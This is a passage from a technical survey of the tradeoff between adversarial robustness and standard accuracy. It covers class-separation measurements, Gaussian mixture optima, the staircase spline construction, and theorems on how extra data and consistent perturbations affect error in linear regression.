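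The other reply is that even if a perfect classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features, so robust training would still make them less accurate. This is probably true of many networks, but if a perfect classifier exists, the conflict isn't in the distribution. The difficulty would then be finding that classifier, and more data or a better training method could help.

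### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tried to settle the question by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their datasets included SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. If the smallest such distance in a dataset is more than twice the attack radius, the perturbation sets of differently labelled images never overlap.

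| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Attack radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

After Yang and colleagues excluded a few duplicated or very noisy images from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, all the distances were at least three times the attack radius. On MNIST, the perturbation sets would not overlap even at the usual radius of 0.3.

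They also proved that separation is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. If any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest member. An input that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier is right on every input, attacked or not.

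The classes in the two earlier examples are not separated in this way. Zhang and colleagues' stripes touch, and Tsipras and colleagues' classes overlap because a normal distribution can produce any value. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification is not intrinsic.

The measurements don't establish that the theorem applies, because it requires every possible image to be separated and the table covers only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but expect very close images of different classes to be too rare to matter.

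The example with weak features shows that separation between sampled images cannot rule out a conflict between accuracy and robustness in the distribution they come from. In a sample of 50,000 inputs from this example, with 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, any two inputs from opposite classes almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, because there are so many features. The attack radius is 0.06, so the sample would easily pass the separation test. A classifier that memorized the sample could be perfectly accurate and robust on it, but no classifier can be both on new inputs.

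Yang and colleagues' training experiments are better evidence that current methods fall short of any such limit. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of the unaltered training images but only 83.5% of the test images. They added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, dropout raised a TRADES network's standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy against 10-step PGD from 54.4% to 62.4%. No training method could have improved both if the original network had been at a limit set by the distribution.

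But dropout didn't eliminate the loss of accuracy. The normally trained SVHN network reached 96.7% with dropout. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks reached at most 86.4% standard accuracy, compared with 93.9% for normal training. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the remaining difference is inevitable.

### When two normal distributions conflict

For some distributions, theorists can state exactly when the most accurate classifier differs from the most robust one. Suppose that the two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ and the same covariance matrix S, and that the attacker can move an input by an ℓ2 distance of up to ρ, which is less than the length of μ. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the best weights for a classifier that predicts the sign of wᵀx, building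 on closely related results from 2019 and 2020:

for standard accuracy, w = S⁻¹μ

for robust accuracy, w = (S + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ‖(S + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ρ

No classifier of any kind does better on either measure. The number τ is zero without an attacker and grows with ρ. If the features are uncorrelated and feature i has variance sᵢ, the weights are μᵢ/sᵢ for standard accuracy and μᵢ/(sᵢ + τ) for robust accuracy. A feature with a small mean and a very small variance is therefore useful for standard accuracy, but an attacker can easily overwhelm it.

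For example, if the first feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01, then τ = 1 corresponds to an attack radius of about 0.54.

| Classifier | Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for standard accuracy | (1, 20) | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best for robust accuracy | (0.5, 0.2) | 86.0% | 69.2% |

If both features had the same variance, adding τ would shrink both weights by the same factor and leave the predictions unchanged. The same classifier would then be best on both measures, and robustness would cost no standard accuracy. With an ℓ∞ attacker, equal variances don't remove the conflict. The best robust classifier ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than ε, as in the construction of Tsipras and colleagues. (Linear regression has its own population-level conflict when the adversary's radius is fixed.)

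Kumano applied this analysis to transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. These models read a list of labelled examples and classify a new input without changing their weights. If the model has enough layers, adversarial training on many such tasks brings its robust error as close as desired to the lowest any classifier can reach. Kumano proved that this training can also lower standard accuracy, even with infinitely many tasks and examples. After normal training, however, robust error stays a fixed amount above the minimum no matter how much data there is, unless the features that distinguish the classes all have the same variance.

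Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on photographs. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, standard accuracy went from 78.0% to 74.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs, while robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%. The theorem doesn't cover these models or images, so the drops in standard accuracy may have other causes.

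### How the conflict shrinks with the attack radius

The conflict between robustness and accuracy can be small. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, measured how far the decision boundary of the most robust classifier can be from that of the Bayes classifier in two-class problems with no restriction on the classifier. Within any bounded region, the distance is at most a constant times √ε if the Bayes boundary may have corners, and at most a constant times ε if it is smooth.

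The theorem requires the two classes to have continuous densities and the Bayes classifier's preference for one class to grow steadily with distance from its boundary. The proof is by contradiction: if the most robust classifier's positive region extended far into an area where negative examples are more common, cutting a ball out of that region would reduce its robust error, so it could not have been the most robust.

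Morris and colleagues contrast this with earlier conflicts, which they attribute to simple classifiers, and they describe the result of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers. But that theorem covers every classifier, so a richer model wouldn't avoid the conflict. The two results are compatible for other reasons. The loss of standard accuracy depends on how many inputs lie between the two boundaries, as well as on the distance between them. Also, the constant typically grows in proportion to the number of features when the boundary is smooth. With 10,000 features and ε = 0.06, the product of the two is 600, which is too large to be a useful limit for features that mostly lie between −4 and 4.

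Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets. The number of examples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of features d, at least as fast as (1/ε)^(1.5d), where ε is the radius. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 features and a radius of 0.031, this expression gives a number with almost 7,000 digits, while the training set has 50,000 images.

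## 2019 to 2020: Limited data as the cause

The explanations so far assume either that the perturbations change the best prediction or that the model is too simple to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues thought neither assumption fits large networks and invisible perturbations, so in 2019 they asked whether the finite training set could be the cause.

This question is hard to answer with neural networks, because adversarial training might also do badly if gradient descent gets stuck. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore constructed a regression problem with a convex loss, for which every local minimum is also a global minimum. If adversarial training still does worse on this problem, the optimizer isn't the cause.

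### The staircase problem

The input x is a single number. It is nearly always one of the whole numbers 0, 1, …, s − 1, but with a small probability δ it lies a distance ε to the left or right of one, where ε is less than 1/2. The output depends only on the nearest whole number, k:

y = m·k + noise

T(x) = {k − ε, k, k + ε}

With slope m = 1, the true function looks like a staircase, level around each whole number and one unit higher around the next. A perturbed input stays on the same stair, so its expected output doesn't change. A function can be both robust and increasing here because the perturbation sets don't overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' striped example they do, so a function unaffected by perturbations has to be constant everywhere.

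Raghunathan and colleagues made some stairs much rarer than others. They gave each of the first five a weight of 0.2 and each later one 0.01, then scaled the weights to add up to 1. With ten stairs, each of the last five would account for slightly less than 1% of inputs, and a training set of 40 examples would miss more than three of those five on average.

The model is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. The pieces join at every possible input, so the curve can take any set of values there, including the true ones. Both training methods minimize the squared error plus a penalty for bending:

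normal training: min over f of Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

adversarial training: min over f of Σ max over x′ in T(xᵢ) of (f(x′) − yᵢ)² + λ ∫ f″(t)² dt

The second derivative f″ measures how sharply the curve bends, and it is zero for a straight line. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Why the straight line does better

Suppose there are ten stairs and no noise, and the training set contains only the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The line f(x) = x fits these exactly and doesn't bend, so normal training returns it. The line is also correct at the remaining stairs, 5 through 9. It is wrong only at the shifted inputs, where it misses by ε, so its standard error is δε². If δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, this is about 0.0006.

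Adversarial training also requires an output of 4 at 3.75 and 4.25, and similarly for the other stairs, so the line no longer fits. The smoothest curve that does fit is a rounded staircase, which is nearly level at the last training point. Bending further would add to the penalty, so the curve continues in the same direction and predicts about 4 for every later stair. If it stays exactly level, it misses the last five stairs by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors sum to 55, and each stair has a probability of just under 1%, so the standard error is about 0.5. This is more than 800 times the line's error, even though every extra value the curve had to fit was correct.

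A single extra point can be enough. In their 2020 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues started with the same five training inputs, in a version of the problem where each stair extends only to the right, and added one correctly labelled point at a time. Extra whole numbers made no difference. Extra points at 2.5, 3.5 or 4.5 increased the error, and the harm was greatest near the edge of the data, where the added point changes the direction in which the curve continues. (With a suitable choice of probabilities, the ratio between the two errors grows without limit as the number of stairs increases.)

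The 2019 simulations used noisy outputs and random training sets. With few examples, adversarial training had higher standard error than standard training. Its robust error was lower at every sample size, so this was a real tradeoff. Poor tuning doesn't explain these differences, because Raghunathan and colleagues chose the λ that gave the lowest test error for each method and sample size.

As the training set grew, the difference in standard error shrank and eventually changed sign. With 25,000 examples, the data included every stair, so no extrapolation was needed. Adversarial training then had an advantage because it fits the shifted inputs from the start, while normal training fits these rare inputs only once they appear in the data. More labelled data therefore solves the problem here. Unlabelled inputs can provide much of the same benefit, which is the idea behind robust self-training.

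The harm can occur without a search for the worst perturbation. Raghunathan and colleagues got a similar result when they trained on random members of T(x) instead. The harm can also occur without noise, but it requires a staircase steep enough that the true function is complicated and few enough shifted inputs that a simple line has a low error.

### Why the two methods agree with unlimited data

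The simulations suggest that both methods approach the same function, and a short proof confirms that they have the same target. Let f* be the function that gives the average correct output for each input. No function has a lower expected squared loss. If f* takes the same value throughout each perturbation set, an attacker can't change its predictions, so its robust error equals its standard error. For any other function f, it follows that

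L_rob(f) ≥ L_std(f) ≥ L_std(f*) = L_rob(f*)

The first inequality holds because T(x) contains x, and the second because f* is the best predictor on unaltered inputs. So f* minimizes both errors. Any other minimizer of the robust error must also have the lowest possible standard error, so it agrees with f* on essentially all inputs. The smoothness penalty doesn't change this conclusion, since the squared errors add up over the examples and a fixed penalty matters less as more examples are added.

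The same argument works for classification if the loss counts wrong labels. The perturbations may then change the label probabilities, as long as the most probable label stays the same. In both cases, the model must also be able to represent the best predictor, which the spline can do but a straight line could not.

### When the true function is flat

When the slope m is 0, all the stairs are at the same height, so the best predictor is a horizontal line, which is both robust and simple. In this case, adversarial training had lower standard error than standard training at every sample size Raghunathan and colleagues tried.

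Adversarial training does better because it averages out noise. Suppose that ε = 0.25, the true output is always 0, and the training set contains two noisy observations, 0.3 at x = 0 and −0.3 at x = 0.25. With normal training, a straight line through both points fits them exactly and has no bend, but its slope is −2.4, so it predicts −9.3 at x = 4. With adversarial training, both observations apply to the whole stair, so the best single value there is their average, 0. The smoothest curve that equals 0 at all three of the stair's points is the correct horizontal line. Without noise, adversarial training loses this advantage.

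MNIST seems to resemble this case. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on between 120 and all 60,000 of its training digits. Networks trained adversarially at radius 0.3 made fewer errors on ordinary digits than normally trained ones. The advantage was largest for the smallest subsets and faded as both kinds of network approached the same low error. This fits the idea that robust predictors are simple on MNIST, although nobody measured their complexity directly.

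### The CIFAR-10 subsampling experiment

To see whether CIFAR-10 behaves like the steep staircase, Raghunathan and colleagues trained the WRN-40-2 network on the full training set of 50,000 images and on subsets of 25,000, 10,000, 6,250, 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250. They compared normal training with PGD training at radii of 1/255, 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255, and averaged two runs at most sizes and five at the smallest. All the networks classified every unaltered training image correctly, and most of the adversarially trained ones also classified more than 98% of the attacked training images correctly.

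The gap in standard error narrowed as the training set grew, but it did not close in the experiment, even with all 50,000 images. Raghunathan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that it "should close" with more samples, and repeated the claim in 2020. This is an extrapolation, because a gap shrinking towards zero and one shrinking towards a small positive number could look the same over this range.

Some narrowing of the gap is also expected because both networks make fewer errors with more data. On the full training set, the network trained at 2/255 still made 36% more errors than the normally trained one. The experiment also went only up to a radius of 4/255, and the loss of accuracy is much larger at the usual 8/255.

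With only 100 images, adversarial training could be slightly better than normal training, though Raghunathan and colleagues left this size out of their plots because accuracy was so low. Tsipras and colleagues had seen a similar benefit with small training sets. So as the training set grows, the gap first widens and then narrows, and the staircase doesn't reproduce the widening.

### How more data can widen the gap

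Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that this kind of widening can occur and sometimes continues indefinitely. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, and each feature is normally distributed with mean μy and standard deviation σ given the label. The attacker can change every feature by up to ε. The loss is −y·wᵀx, so it falls as the score wᵀx moves further in the direction of the correct label. No weight may exceed W in absolute value.

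With a single feature, the training data matter only through u, the average of yᵢxᵢ, which is an estimate of μ. Normal training maximizes u·w and so picks the largest weight with the same sign as u. The attacker can lower the score by ε|w|, so adversarial training maximizes

u·w − ε|w|

If |u| is greater than ε, the result is the same as for normal training. If |u| is smaller, every non-zero weight makes this expression negative, so the best weight is zero and the classifier does not use the feature.

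Chen and colleagues mistakenly gave the feature a full-size weight with the wrong sign here whenever |u| is less than ε. Correcting this halves the gap at every sample size but leaves the rest of their theorem intact. The table gives the corrected gap in expected loss for μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1. A gap of 1 means that the normally trained model uses the feature and the adversarially trained model does not.

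| Training examples | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

With one example, u is so noisy that neither method learns much. With more examples, normal training learns the right sign, but u is still often below ε, so adversarial training often ignores the feature. If ε is less than μ, u eventually settles above ε, both methods give the feature the same weight, and the gap closes. If ε is greater than μ, u settles below ε and the gap keeps growing towards its limit.

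For ε below μ, Chen and colleagues proved that the gap rises at least as long as the number of examples is less than

max{ 1.5, 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) } · (σ/μ)²

The logarithm makes the rising stage arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ, but the factor (σ/μ)² often matters more. For features as weak as those in Tsipras and colleagues' earlier example (μ = 0.03, σ = 1), the gap rises for at least the first 1,666 examples, however small ε is.

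Chen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is "provably unavoidable" for existing methods of adversarial training. That is too strong, because under their own theorem the gap vanishes with enough data whenever ε is below every feature's mean.

They also simulated linear regression with one input and a true coefficient of 1. When the input had a standard normal distribution, the gap grew with every increase from 1 to 20 examples, even at a radius of 0.05, but it started far below zero. With one example, normal training divides the noisy output by the input, which may be close to zero, so the expected error is infinite. Adversarial training avoids this by keeping the coefficient small. Much of the early growth in the gap therefore comes from normal training's error falling from a very high level.

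### How more data can raise the error itself

A widening gap doesn't mean that the adversarially trained model is getting worse, since normal training may just be improving faster. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, therefore looked at the adversarially trained model's own loss on unaltered inputs. For the same normal distributions and the same loss function, they described three cases:

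- Against a weak adversary, more data always lowers the loss.
- Against a medium adversary, with ε slightly below μ, the loss falls, then rises, then falls again.
- Against a strong adversary, with ε at or above μ, the loss eventually rises and keeps rising.

Their proof uses the same mistaken weight, and here the mistake matters more. With the correct weight of zero, the expected loss for one feature is

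−Wμ · [ P(u > ε) − P(u < −ε) ]

When ε is below μ, the expression in brackets grows with the number of examples, so the loss always falls and the medium case disappears. The strong case remains when ε is greater than μ. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the loss rises from −0.30 with 4 examples to −0.16 with 16 and −0.01 with 100, as adversarial training becomes increasingly likely to ignore a useful feature.

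The rise and fall does appear in a simulation that doesn't depend on the formula. Min and colleagues trained a classifier that labels a number positive if it is above a threshold, using a loss that counts errors, with μ = σ = 1. Beyond the first three examples, test error fell steadily at radii up to 0.5. Between 0.7 and 1.0 it rose and then fell, and above 1 it kept rising. At radii above 1, the attacker can move the average member of each class past the average member of the other, and the most robust threshold puts every input in the same class, so more data brings training closer to a useless classifier.

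Min and colleagues also proved such a result for a loss that counts errors, using a constructed problem called the Manhattan model. Inputs lie at N positions along a line, and each position has a positive point at height μ and a negative point at height −μ. The classifier is a boundary whose height can differ from position to position, and it stays at height 0 wherever there are no training data. To protect a positive training point against vertical shifts of up to ε, the boundary has to drop to μ − ε. If ε is greater than 2μ, the boundary is then below the negative point at the same position, so the classifier mislabels that point as positive.

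Sampling a new position therefore lowers the classifier's accuracy there from 100% to 50%, while accuracy stays at 100% at positions that haven't been sampled. With ten positions, the expected standard error is 5% after one example, about 33% after ten and nearly 50% after fifty. If ε is less than 2μ, the error is zero at every sample size.

In other simulations, more data raised the test loss of a support vector machine at a radius of 0.7, even though this radius was smaller than each feature's mean of 1. For linear regression with a standard normal input, more data lowered the loss at small radii and raised it at large ones, with the change occurring at a radius between 0.6 and 0.8. So at a radius of 0.05, the adversarially trained regression improved with more data even as its gap to normal training widened.

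### Which assumptions make the answers differ

The main difference is whether the perturbations are consistent. On the staircase, every member of T(x) has the same expected output, so the proof of a shared optimum applies. In the Manhattan model with ε greater than 2μ, the attacker can push a positive point beyond the negative one. With normal distributions, any shift changes the odds between the two classes, and when ε is greater than μ, the best robust classifier ignores the feature even if it knows the distribution exactly. More data then brings adversarial training closer to a predictor that is inherently less accurate. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues attributed the strong case to perturbations large enough to change the correct output.

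The loss function can also cause the gap. Chen and colleagues proved a similar theorem for features that equal +1 or −1 and match the label with probability (1 + τ)/2. Each feature multiplied by the label therefore averages τ, and the gap persists with unlimited data whenever ε is greater than τ. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the attacker can move a feature from 1 to 0.8 but can't change its sign. If there is only one feature, a classifier that predicts the label from its sign is right 55% of the time with or without an attack, so robustness need not reduce accuracy. Adversarial training still gives the feature no weight, because the loss depends on the size of the score and the attacker can reduce the score by more than the feature contributes on average. The proof for the staircase avoids this problem by using a loss for which the most accurate predictor is also the best under attack.

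The gap can widen for a long time even when it must eventually close, both with Chen and colleagues' weak adversary and in the CIFAR-10 experiment. If CIFAR-10 follows the same pattern as the weak adversary, training sets of 1,250 to 50,000 images are past the point where the gap is widest. The proof of a shared optimum would then imply that the gap eventually reaches zero, provided that invisible noise never changes the most probable label, the network can represent the best classifier, and training finds it. The proof doesn't establish how many images this would take.

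## 2020: The exact condition in noiseless linear regression

The staircase is a single construction, so it can't show how generally standard error rises when correct data are added. In 2020, Raghunathan and colleagues derived an exact formula for the change in standard error when a minimum-norm interpolant has to fit additional correct points. The formula covers every noiseless linear regression, and an example with three parameters is enough to show why the error can rise.

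### A correct point that raises the error

Let the true parameters be θ* = (1, 0, 1), so the output is x₁ + x₃. The training set is the single input (0, 0, 1), with output 1. Fitting it requires the third parameter to be 1 and leaves the other two free, so the minimum-norm interpolant sets them to zero. The standard estimator is therefore (0, 0, 1), and only its first parameter is wrong.

Suppose that the perturbation set of each input x contains x + t(1, 1, −1) for every t between −1 and 1. These perturbations are consistent because x₁ rises by as much as x₃ falls and x₂ has no effect on the output. With t = 1, the training input becomes (1, 1, 0), and its correct output is still 1. An estimator that also fits this point needs θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The shortest solution sets both parameters to ½, so the augmented estimator is (½, ½, 1). This halves the error in the first parameter but introduces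 an error of ½ in the second, which was correct before.

The cost of that exchange depends on the population covariance. With Σ = diag(1, 10, 1), the standard errors are

standard estimator: 1 · 1² = 1

augmented estimator: 1 · (½)² + 10 · (½)² = 2.75

To compare robust errors, we also need the distribution of the inputs, so let them be normal with mean zero. Under attack, the standard estimator's prediction is off by |x₁ + t|. The attacker gives t the same sign as x₁, so the squared error is (|x₁| + 1)², which averages 2 + 2√(2/π), or about 3.60. The augmented estimator's prediction changes by t(½ + ½ − 1) = 0 under attack, so its robust error equals its standard error, 2.75. The extra point therefore lowers robust error from 3.60 to 2.75 but raises standard error from 1 to 2.75.

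The table shows what happens as the second eigenvalue of Σ, λ₂, varies while the other two stay at 1.

| λ₂ | Standard estimator, standard error | Standard estimator, robust error | Augmented estimator, both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.60 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.60 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.60 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.60 | 5.25 |

The augmented estimator's standard error is (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 and the standard estimator's is λ₁, so the extra point raises standard error exactly when λ₂ is greater than 3λ₁. When λ₁ = 1, there is a tradeoff only for λ₂ between 3 and about 13.4. Above that range, fitting the perturbed point increases both standard and robust error.

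The true parameters matter too. If θ₁* + θ₂* is positive, the point (1, 1, 0) raises standard error exactly when

λ₂(θ₁* − 3θ₂*) > λ₁(3θ₁* − θ₂*)

For example, with θ₁* = 1 and θ₂* = 0.2, the added point raises the error only if λ₂ is more than seven times λ₁. If θ₂* is between a third of θ₁* and three times θ₁*, the point doesn't raise the error whatever the eigenvalues are, because an equal split is then close enough to the true values.

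### The general formula

Let P be the projection onto the null space of the original training data, and Q the projection onto the null space of the augmented data. Each estimator is zero in the directions that its data leave undetermined, so the standard estimator misses Pθ* and the augmented estimator misses Qθ*. Define

w = Qθ*

v = Pθ* − Qθ*

The vector w is the part of θ* that remains undetermined after the extra points, and v is the part that they determine for the first time. It is also the change in the estimate, θ̂_aug − θ̂_std. The two vectors are perpendicular, because the null space of the augmented data lies inside that of the original data. The standard errors are

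L_std(θ̂_std) = (v + w)ᵀ Σ (v + w)

L_std(θ̂_aug) = wᵀ Σ w

Subtracting gives Theorem 1 of Raghunathan and colleagues:

L_std(θ̂_std) − L_std(θ̂_aug) = vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv

In the example, Pθ* is (1, 0, 0), which splits into v = (½, ½, 0) and w = (½, −½, 0). So vᵀΣv = (1 + 10)/4 = 2.75 and 2wᵀΣv = 2(1 − 10)/4 = −4.5. The sum is −1.75, which matches 1 − 2.75.

The term vᵀΣv is never negative, and it measures the benefit of learning v. The term 2wᵀΣv can have either sign. It is twice the average of (xᵀv)(xᵀw), so it is negative when the two missing parts tend to push predictions in opposite directions. The standard estimator in the example is off by x₁, which we can write as

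x₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2

Both fractions are usually large because x₂ is large, but their x₂ terms cancel. The extra point, though correct, does harm here because it removes the error (x₁ + x₂)/2 and leaves (x₁ − x₂)/2 with nothing to offset it.

A consistent perturbation can still include harmful directions. It can have any component in the null space of the training data, as long as a change in the determined directions keeps the output the same. In the example, adding (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 1, and subtracting 1 from x₃ cancels the increase. Such a correction exists unless every training output is zero.

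### Extra points that cannot do harm

Theorem 1 also identifies cases where correct extra points never raise standard error, whatever θ* is.

If Σ is a multiple of the identity, Σ = cI, then wᵀΣv = c·wᵀv = 0 because v and w are perpendicular, and the standard error falls by c‖v‖². Raghunathan and colleagues describe this as a match between two ways of measuring length. The estimator minimizes the ordinary length of the parameter vector, while standard error weights each direction by Σ. When the weights are all equal, an estimate closer to θ* in ordinary distance also predicts better, but when they differ, it may not. In the example, the squared distance to θ* falls from 1 to ½ while the standard error nearly triples.

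This helps explain why another 2020 paper, *On the Generalization Effects of Linear Transformations in Data Augmentation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues), was more optimistic. It studied ridge regression, which accepts a less exact fit to get a shorter parameter vector. It measured error as the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true parameters, which amounts to assuming Σ = I. The paper found that adding a transformed example with the correct label usually reduces this distance, and reduces it more when the example provides more information about θ*. In experiments on real images, Wu, Zhang and colleagues trained on the transformed copies with the highest loss, much as adversarial training does. Standard accuracy on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, was 1.24 percentage points higher than with RandAugment, which picks transformations at random.

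Extra points are also safe if the augmented data span the whole space, because then w = 0 and the augmented estimator equals θ*. In the example, the first extra point raises the standard error from 1 to 2.75. Adding another point, (1, −1, 0) with output 1, makes the data span the space and lowers the error to 0.

A rich enough perturbation set has the same effect. In *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) point out that training a noiseless linear regression on all the consistent perturbations in a ball reveals the direction of θ* and so recovers θ* exactly. In the example, a ball would include small changes to x₂ alone, and fitting those would force θ₂ to be 0. Consistent perturbations can therefore do harm in this setting only if they don't cover every direction.

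The last safe case is a single extra point whose projection z onto the null space of the original data is an eigenvector of Σ, so that Σz = λz. Since v is a multiple of z, wᵀΣv = λwᵀv = 0 and the point can't raise the error.

The main text of the 2020 paper states this condition for the extra point itself, and only the appendix states it for the projection. An extra point that is an eigenvector of Σ can still raise the standard error. For example, with Σ = diag(1, 1, 10), θ* = (0, 2, 1) and a training input (1, 1, 1) with output 3, the standard estimator is (1, 1, 1) and its standard error is 2. The perturbed input (0, 1.5, 0) also has output 3 and is an eigenvector of Σ, but fitting it changes the estimator to (½, 2, ½) and raises the standard error to 2.75. Its projection, (−½, 1, −½), is not an eigenvector because it mixes directions with eigenvalues 1 and 10.

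Raghunathan and colleagues add the converse that some θ* makes the point harmful if the projection mixes eigenvectors with different eigenvalues. The converse needs a small correction, because no extra point can do harm if the training data leave only one direction undetermined. A point is safe for every θ* exactly when projecting Σz back onto the null space gives a multiple of z.

### How uneven the inputs have to be

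For one extra point and a known θ*, substituting v = (zᵀθ*/‖z‖²)z into Theorem 1 gives an exact test. The standard error does not rise if and only if

zᵀΣz / ‖z‖² ≤ 2 · (zᵀΣPθ*) / (zᵀPθ*)

(If zᵀPθ* = 0, the standard estimator already fits the point, so adding it changes nothing.) The left side of the inequality is the average weight that Σ gives to the direction z. In the example, it is (1 + 10)/2 = 5.5 and the right side is 2, so adding the point increases the error.

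When Pθ*, the part of θ* that the original data don't determine, is an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ, the right side of the test simplifies to 2λ. The left side can't exceed the largest eigenvalue of Σ, so no single extra point can raise the error if the largest eigenvalue is at most twice the smallest.

The factor of two is the best possible. In the example, a point with null-space component (a, b, 0) is safe exactly when

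λ₂/λ₁ ≤ 2 + a²/b²

For (1, 1, 0), this gives the threshold of 3 found earlier. For (1, 10, 0), the threshold is 2.01, and it approaches 2 as the point tilts further towards the second axis. With λ₂/λ₁ = 10, the only safe points that change the estimate have components within about 19° of the first axis. Raghunathan and colleagues plotted such safe regions and found cones around the eigenvectors of Σ. The cones widen as the eigenvalues become more equal and fill the whole space when Σ is the identity.

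For other θ*, an extra point can increase the standard error even when the eigenvalues are only slightly unequal. With Σ = diag(1, 1.1, 1) and θ* = (1, −0.9, 1), the extra point (1, 1, 0) raises the standard error from 1.891 to 1.895. This increase would make little difference in practice, so the size of the change matters at least as much as its direction.

### How much harm is possible

Raghunathan and colleagues related the size of the harm to the complexity of the true function, measured by the squared length of θ*. Their Proposition 1 says that if extra data raise the standard error by more than c, then

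‖θ*‖² − ‖θ̂_std‖² > γc

for some positive γ that depends on Σ and the data but not on θ*. In other words, large harm is possible only if the truth is considerably more complicated than the function that normal training finds.

Taking γ = 1/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of Σ, gives a short proof. The increase in standard error is at most the augmented estimator's standard error, wᵀΣw, which is at most λ_max‖w‖². The term ‖w‖² is at most ‖v‖² + ‖w‖², which equals ‖θ*‖² − ‖θ̂_std‖². In the example, the increase of 1.75 requires this difference in squared norms to be at least 0.175, and it is 1.

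This proof also shows that the proposition is fairly weak. The same bound applies to any standard error, with or without extra data, since an interpolant's error comes only from the part of θ* it misses. A complicated θ* doesn't guarantee harm either. But the proposition fits the flat staircase without noise, where normal training already finds the true function and extra points can't make it worse.

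### Local and global directions in the staircase

A cubic spline is a weighted sum of fixed curves, so fitting the weights is a linear regression. The difference is that a spline minimizes the bending penalty, which has the form θᵀMθ for some matrix M, instead of ‖θ‖². Replacing θ with M^(1/2)θ and each input x with M^(−1/2)x leaves every prediction unchanged and turns the penalty into ordinary squared length. Theorem 1 then applies. (A straight line has no bend, so strictly speaking M needs a tiny adjustment before we can invert it.)

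The safe case Σ = cI becomes Σ = cM in the original coordinates, so harm depends on how the standard error weights each direction relative to the penalty. For the staircase, the two weightings are very different. Raghunathan and colleagues plotted the eigenvectors of the rescaled Σ as functions of the input and found that they were waves. The eigenvalues were largest for slow waves, which change the function's overall shape, and smallest for fast waves, which change it only locally.

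The second derivative of a wave a·sin(ωt) has size aω², so for a fixed amount of bending, the wave's height a is proportional to 1/ω² and its squared height to 1/ω⁴. A wave ten times slower therefore adds about 10,000 times as much to the standard error for the same bending penalty.

The straight line from normal training misses only the local shape of the stairs, and this error has a low weight, like the error in the first parameter of the three-dimensional example. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, and the extra point is at 1.5, on the same stair as 1. The null-space component of this point mixes fast and slow waves, just as (1, 1, 0) mixes a low-weight direction with a high-weight one. The spline with the least bend uses both to fit the point, and the slow waves make its predictions worse far away. An extra point at 5 does not raise the error, because the line is already correct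 there and v = 0.

The harm can be arbitrarily large. Raghunathan and colleagues built a family of staircases with s stairs, in which the upper half has a total probability of c/s, for a constant c below 1, and the number of training examples grows in proportion to s. Shifted inputs are so rare that the training data almost always contain only whole numbers. Normal training then fits the straight line, and its standard error shrinks at least as fast as 1/s. The augmented estimator has to be level across the whole width of every stair in the training data, so if the highest of those stairs is in the lower half, its predictions are wrong on every stair in the upper half.

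With 100 stairs, 100 examples and c = 0.5, the training set contains no stair from the upper half about 61% of the time. In that case the spline misses successive upper stairs by at least 1, 2, …, 50, so the standard error is at least 4.3. With 1,000 stairs and 1,000 examples, the corresponding lower bound is about 42. The augmented estimator's error thus grows at least in proportion to s while the standard estimator's error shrinks, and the ratio of the first to the second grows at least as fast as s².

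### Other ways of choosing an interpolant

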